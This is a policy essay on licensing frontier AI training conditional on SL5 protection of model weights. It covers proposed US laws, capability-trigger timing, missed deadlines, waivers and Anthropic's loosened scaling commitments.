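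Illinois goes further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that large frontier developers must adopt safeguards against theft of their weights, tampering and unauthorised access. Unless a regulator specifies which class of attacker such safeguards must stop, a company and a prosecutor could disagree about how much protection is enough. A defence that stops criminals may be reasonable by the standards of most industries but still fail against an OC4 operation.

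The federal government has so far ruled out licences. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licences, preclearance or permits. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework's details. The framework, like any check before release, does little to protect weights during training.

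Several proposals in Congress would go beyond the order. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release and generally to follow its recommendations. The NSA would review the models for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closer to controlling training. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary might have trouble applying that standard to weak security, because a company's weights can be easy to steal for years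 without anyone being able to show that a theft is imminent.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, is the closest thing to a public scale of security levels. Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each. They would publish the levels and a plan to implement them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

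Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. During development, they would check whether the safeguards matched the risk and protected the model from theft and misuse. This would solve one problem with certification, because the examiners wouldn't report to the company's chief executive. But the proposal doesn't mention SL5 or specify what should happen if a model reached a hazard level for which adequate safeguards didn't yet exist. Its six months are for writing the rules, and developers would need far longer to build whatever the top level required.

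The proposal bases its security levels partly on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which allow private organisations to work even at the highest level, 4. The Texas Biomedical Research Institute, a private non-profit in San Antonio, runs a biosafety level 4 laboratory. However, that laboratory could be built with known methods, and some of the methods needed for SL5 training have yet to be developed.

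Another proposal would make it harder for a developer to own a secure site. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she hasn't yet introduced as a bill, would require AI companies to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. A developer would then have to rent its SL5 site. Ten years is also much too long between security checks, so a charter would need separate security deadlines.

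A narrower law might have a better chance. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could require companies to stop foreign theft of their weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks members of both parties would support this. Such a law would make security a condition of training without creating a full licensing system. It would still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that China is already stealing weights, though no theft has been publicly confirmed.

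### If the danger arrives before the security

Suppose the licence uses capability levels and requires SL5 once a model can do the work of an AI researcher. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If SL5 became available between the start of 2028 and the end of 2029, developers would wait up to about 21 months before they could train the next model.

That range assumes the protections are working on the day SL5 "arrives". If developers are not ready to switch over until the end of 2029, the longest wait becomes 27 months. To avoid any wait, a developer that needed the full six months would have to be ready by the end of September 2027, earlier than the Task Force's goal, and begin activation before the trigger.

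The trigger could also come sooner. Wiblin thinks full automation of AI research may be possible as early as 2027. The table gives the wait for two trigger dates, counted from the end of the month.

| When SL5 is working | Trigger in June 2027 | Trigger in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 6 months | None |
| End of 2029 | 30 months | 21 months |
| Middle of 2030 | 36 months | 27 months |
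| End of 2031 | 54 months | 45 months |

The last row roughly matches RAND's five-year example, counted from late 2026. Even in that case, the wait would be shorter than if a halt began now, and developers could train and sell models up to the threshold in the meantime. But a 21-month wait would still be longer than the lead American developers are thought to have over Chinese ones.

A regulator could shorten the wait by setting an earlier trigger. If capabilities double every d months and preparation takes n months, the trigger has to be set at 1/2^(n/d) of the dangerous level. Fist and colleagues give doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity.

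For a switch-over of six months, the trigger would have to be set at about half the dangerous level, which is a manageable margin. For 21 months of preparation, it would have to be an eighth of that level with the slower doubling time and an eighteenth with the faster one. For five years of work, it would have to be about 1/380 and 1/4,000. These fractions are only illustrative, because nobody can measure danger precisely on a single scale. They show why capability is a reasonable signal for activating a site that already exists but a poor one for starting to build it, since construction should have been under way for years by the time a model's capabilities provided any useful warning.

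The licence would also have to specify what developers may do during the wait. If they could do nothing, their best researchers might leave. The regulator could let them repeat training runs no larger than their last one, improve existing models in ways that didn't add dangerous abilities, and continue security work. Fist and colleagues have suggested something similar for automated AI research. They propose setting danger thresholds in advance and, if a model passes one, giving companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work and spreading the benefits of existing AI.

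### Deadlines nobody meets

If an SL5 deadline approached and no developer was ready, the regulator would have to either stop all frontier training or grant more time. A regulator is much less likely to shut down a whole industry than a single company, so each developer would have less reason to hurry if it expected the others to be late too.

The REAL ID Act is a discouraging precedent for phased requirements. Congress passed it in 2005, and it required state driving licences to meet security standards by May 2008 to be accepted at airports. Meeting those standards was easier than building an SL5 data centre, but many states still weren't ready, and the government extended the deadline repeatedly. Airports began to enforce the rule in May 2025, 17 years late.

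If even one developer finished on time, the regulator could keep the deadline without ending frontier training, and that developer, having spent the money, would have a strong reason to insist on it. But enforcing the deadline would also give that developer a temporary monopoly on frontier training. Smaller penalties could make this less likely. For example, a developer that missed a construction milestone might lose the right to use more computing than in its last run until it caught up. Officials would probably be more willing to impose that than to revoke a licence worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

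Milestones also make it clear sooner whether the final date is realistic. If every developer is a year late in ordering secure chips, the legislature can find out whether the chips exist before it has to decide whether to order a halt.

### Dangerous abilities found too late

Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. If a licence tied security requirements to capability levels, a dangerous model would therefore be left on machines with SL3 or SL4 protection. Ordering the developer to improve its security wouldn't help if a foreign intelligence service had already copied the weights.

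Regulators have therefore used the amount of computing in a training run as a stand-in for capability, since they can know it in advance. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard and expects governments to raise the figure over time so that it catches only a few frontier models. Raising it makes sense as a way to avoid burdening smaller companies but less sense for security, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed halved every eight months, as it did on average between 2012 and 2023, a dangerous model would need only an eighth as much after two years, and a threshold meant to catch it would have to fall.

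Testing each major checkpoint during the run would help. If one came close to the SL5 threshold, the developer could stop the run, encrypt the checkpoint and put it on a disconnected drive in a guarded vault. A drive in a vault is easier to guard than thousands of working machines. The developer would lose some weeks or months of training, but could resume from the checkpoint once it had a suitable site.

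The timing of reports matters too. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, under which developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Six months may be reasonable for a public report. But if the regulator also reviewed a model's security level only every six months, a dangerous model could be inadequately protected for up to six months, which is as long as a complete switch to SL5 should take.

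Tests can also miss an ability that someone later finds a way to bring out. A careful regulator would therefore require SL5 somewhat below the capability level it considered dangerous. Developers would complain about the expense, and some would be paying for security they didn't need.

### Temporary waivers

A licensing body will probably have to grant some exceptions. A developer might meet every condition except the use of tamper-resistant chips, which no supplier sells. Refusing the licence would punish the developer for the chipmaker's delay. But if the body waives the condition for this year's training run, the developer will stop pressing the chipmaker for the chips, and the body will find it hard to refuse another waiver next year if they are still unavailable.

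Some current proposals include a similar exception for government delays. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and would permit release if the government didn't finish in time. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, notes that the federal testing office, CAISI, couldn't block a model, and that developers could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The strength of the rule would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing.

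An SL5 licence with the same default would let a developer train whenever the inspectors were late. A government that disliked the rule could weaken it by cutting the inspectors' budget. If no decision meant no licence, the same cuts would stop private training. One compromise would be to let a developer still waiting for a decision repeat its last approved run, but not start a larger one. That would keep the company working without exposing a more powerful model to theft.

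The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification rule for contractors, 32 CFR Part 170, shows how to limit a waiver. A contractor that narrowly misses the standard can receive a conditional status, which expires unless it closes the remaining gaps within 180 days. It can't postpone certain critical requirements. Similarly, an AI licence could give a developer 180 extra days to install an alarm system but prohibit training on machines with an open connection to the internet as soon as SL5 applied.

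This wouldn't fully solve the missing chips problem, because 180 days is too short to design new ones. In the meantime, the regulator could require other protections, such as more guards and fewer people near the machines, and publish its reason each time it renewed a waiver. If every developer needed the same waiver year after year, that would be good evidence that the standard was wrong or that the government should help the chipmaker.

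### What happened to Anthropic's own ladder

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest public record of a company setting rising security requirements for itself. But *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that, in a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed or came close to a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

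The February 2026 rewrite loosened the commitment further. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, who build the dangerous models anyway. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

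The obvious reply is that a public rule would bind every American developer at once and so remove this reason to retreat. OpenAI similarly argues in its blueprint that voluntary commitments and company policies aren't enough. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could alone endanger the public.

Anthropic's recent behaviour supports this. It is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The company is thus willing to wait at least four times as long if its competitors have to as well. Its six-week training delay is short compared with what SL5 might require, although Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet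 With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic postponed a training run partly for weight security nine months after it had dropped its pledge to pause, although no law required the delay. Companies can evidently do more than their policies require. But outsiders can't rely on this, because a developer could cancel a voluntary delay soon after a rival released a better model.

A binding rule wouldn't remove every reason to retreat, because foreign developers would remain outside it. The rule also wouldn't make SL5 achievable. If companies can't reach SL5 without a government's help, requiring it without providing that help would only lead to refused licences.

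Legislatures and regulators can also retreat from a requirement. Developers under a voluntary policy compete, and each worries that the others will cheat, but if none of them can meet a common deadline, they all benefit from an extension and can lobby for it together. A developer that had already built its site would be the exception, so the rule would be more secure if one developer finished early. Public money for the first site, open to more than one company, would make that more likely and give the regulator a working example to inspect before enforcing the standard on everyone else.
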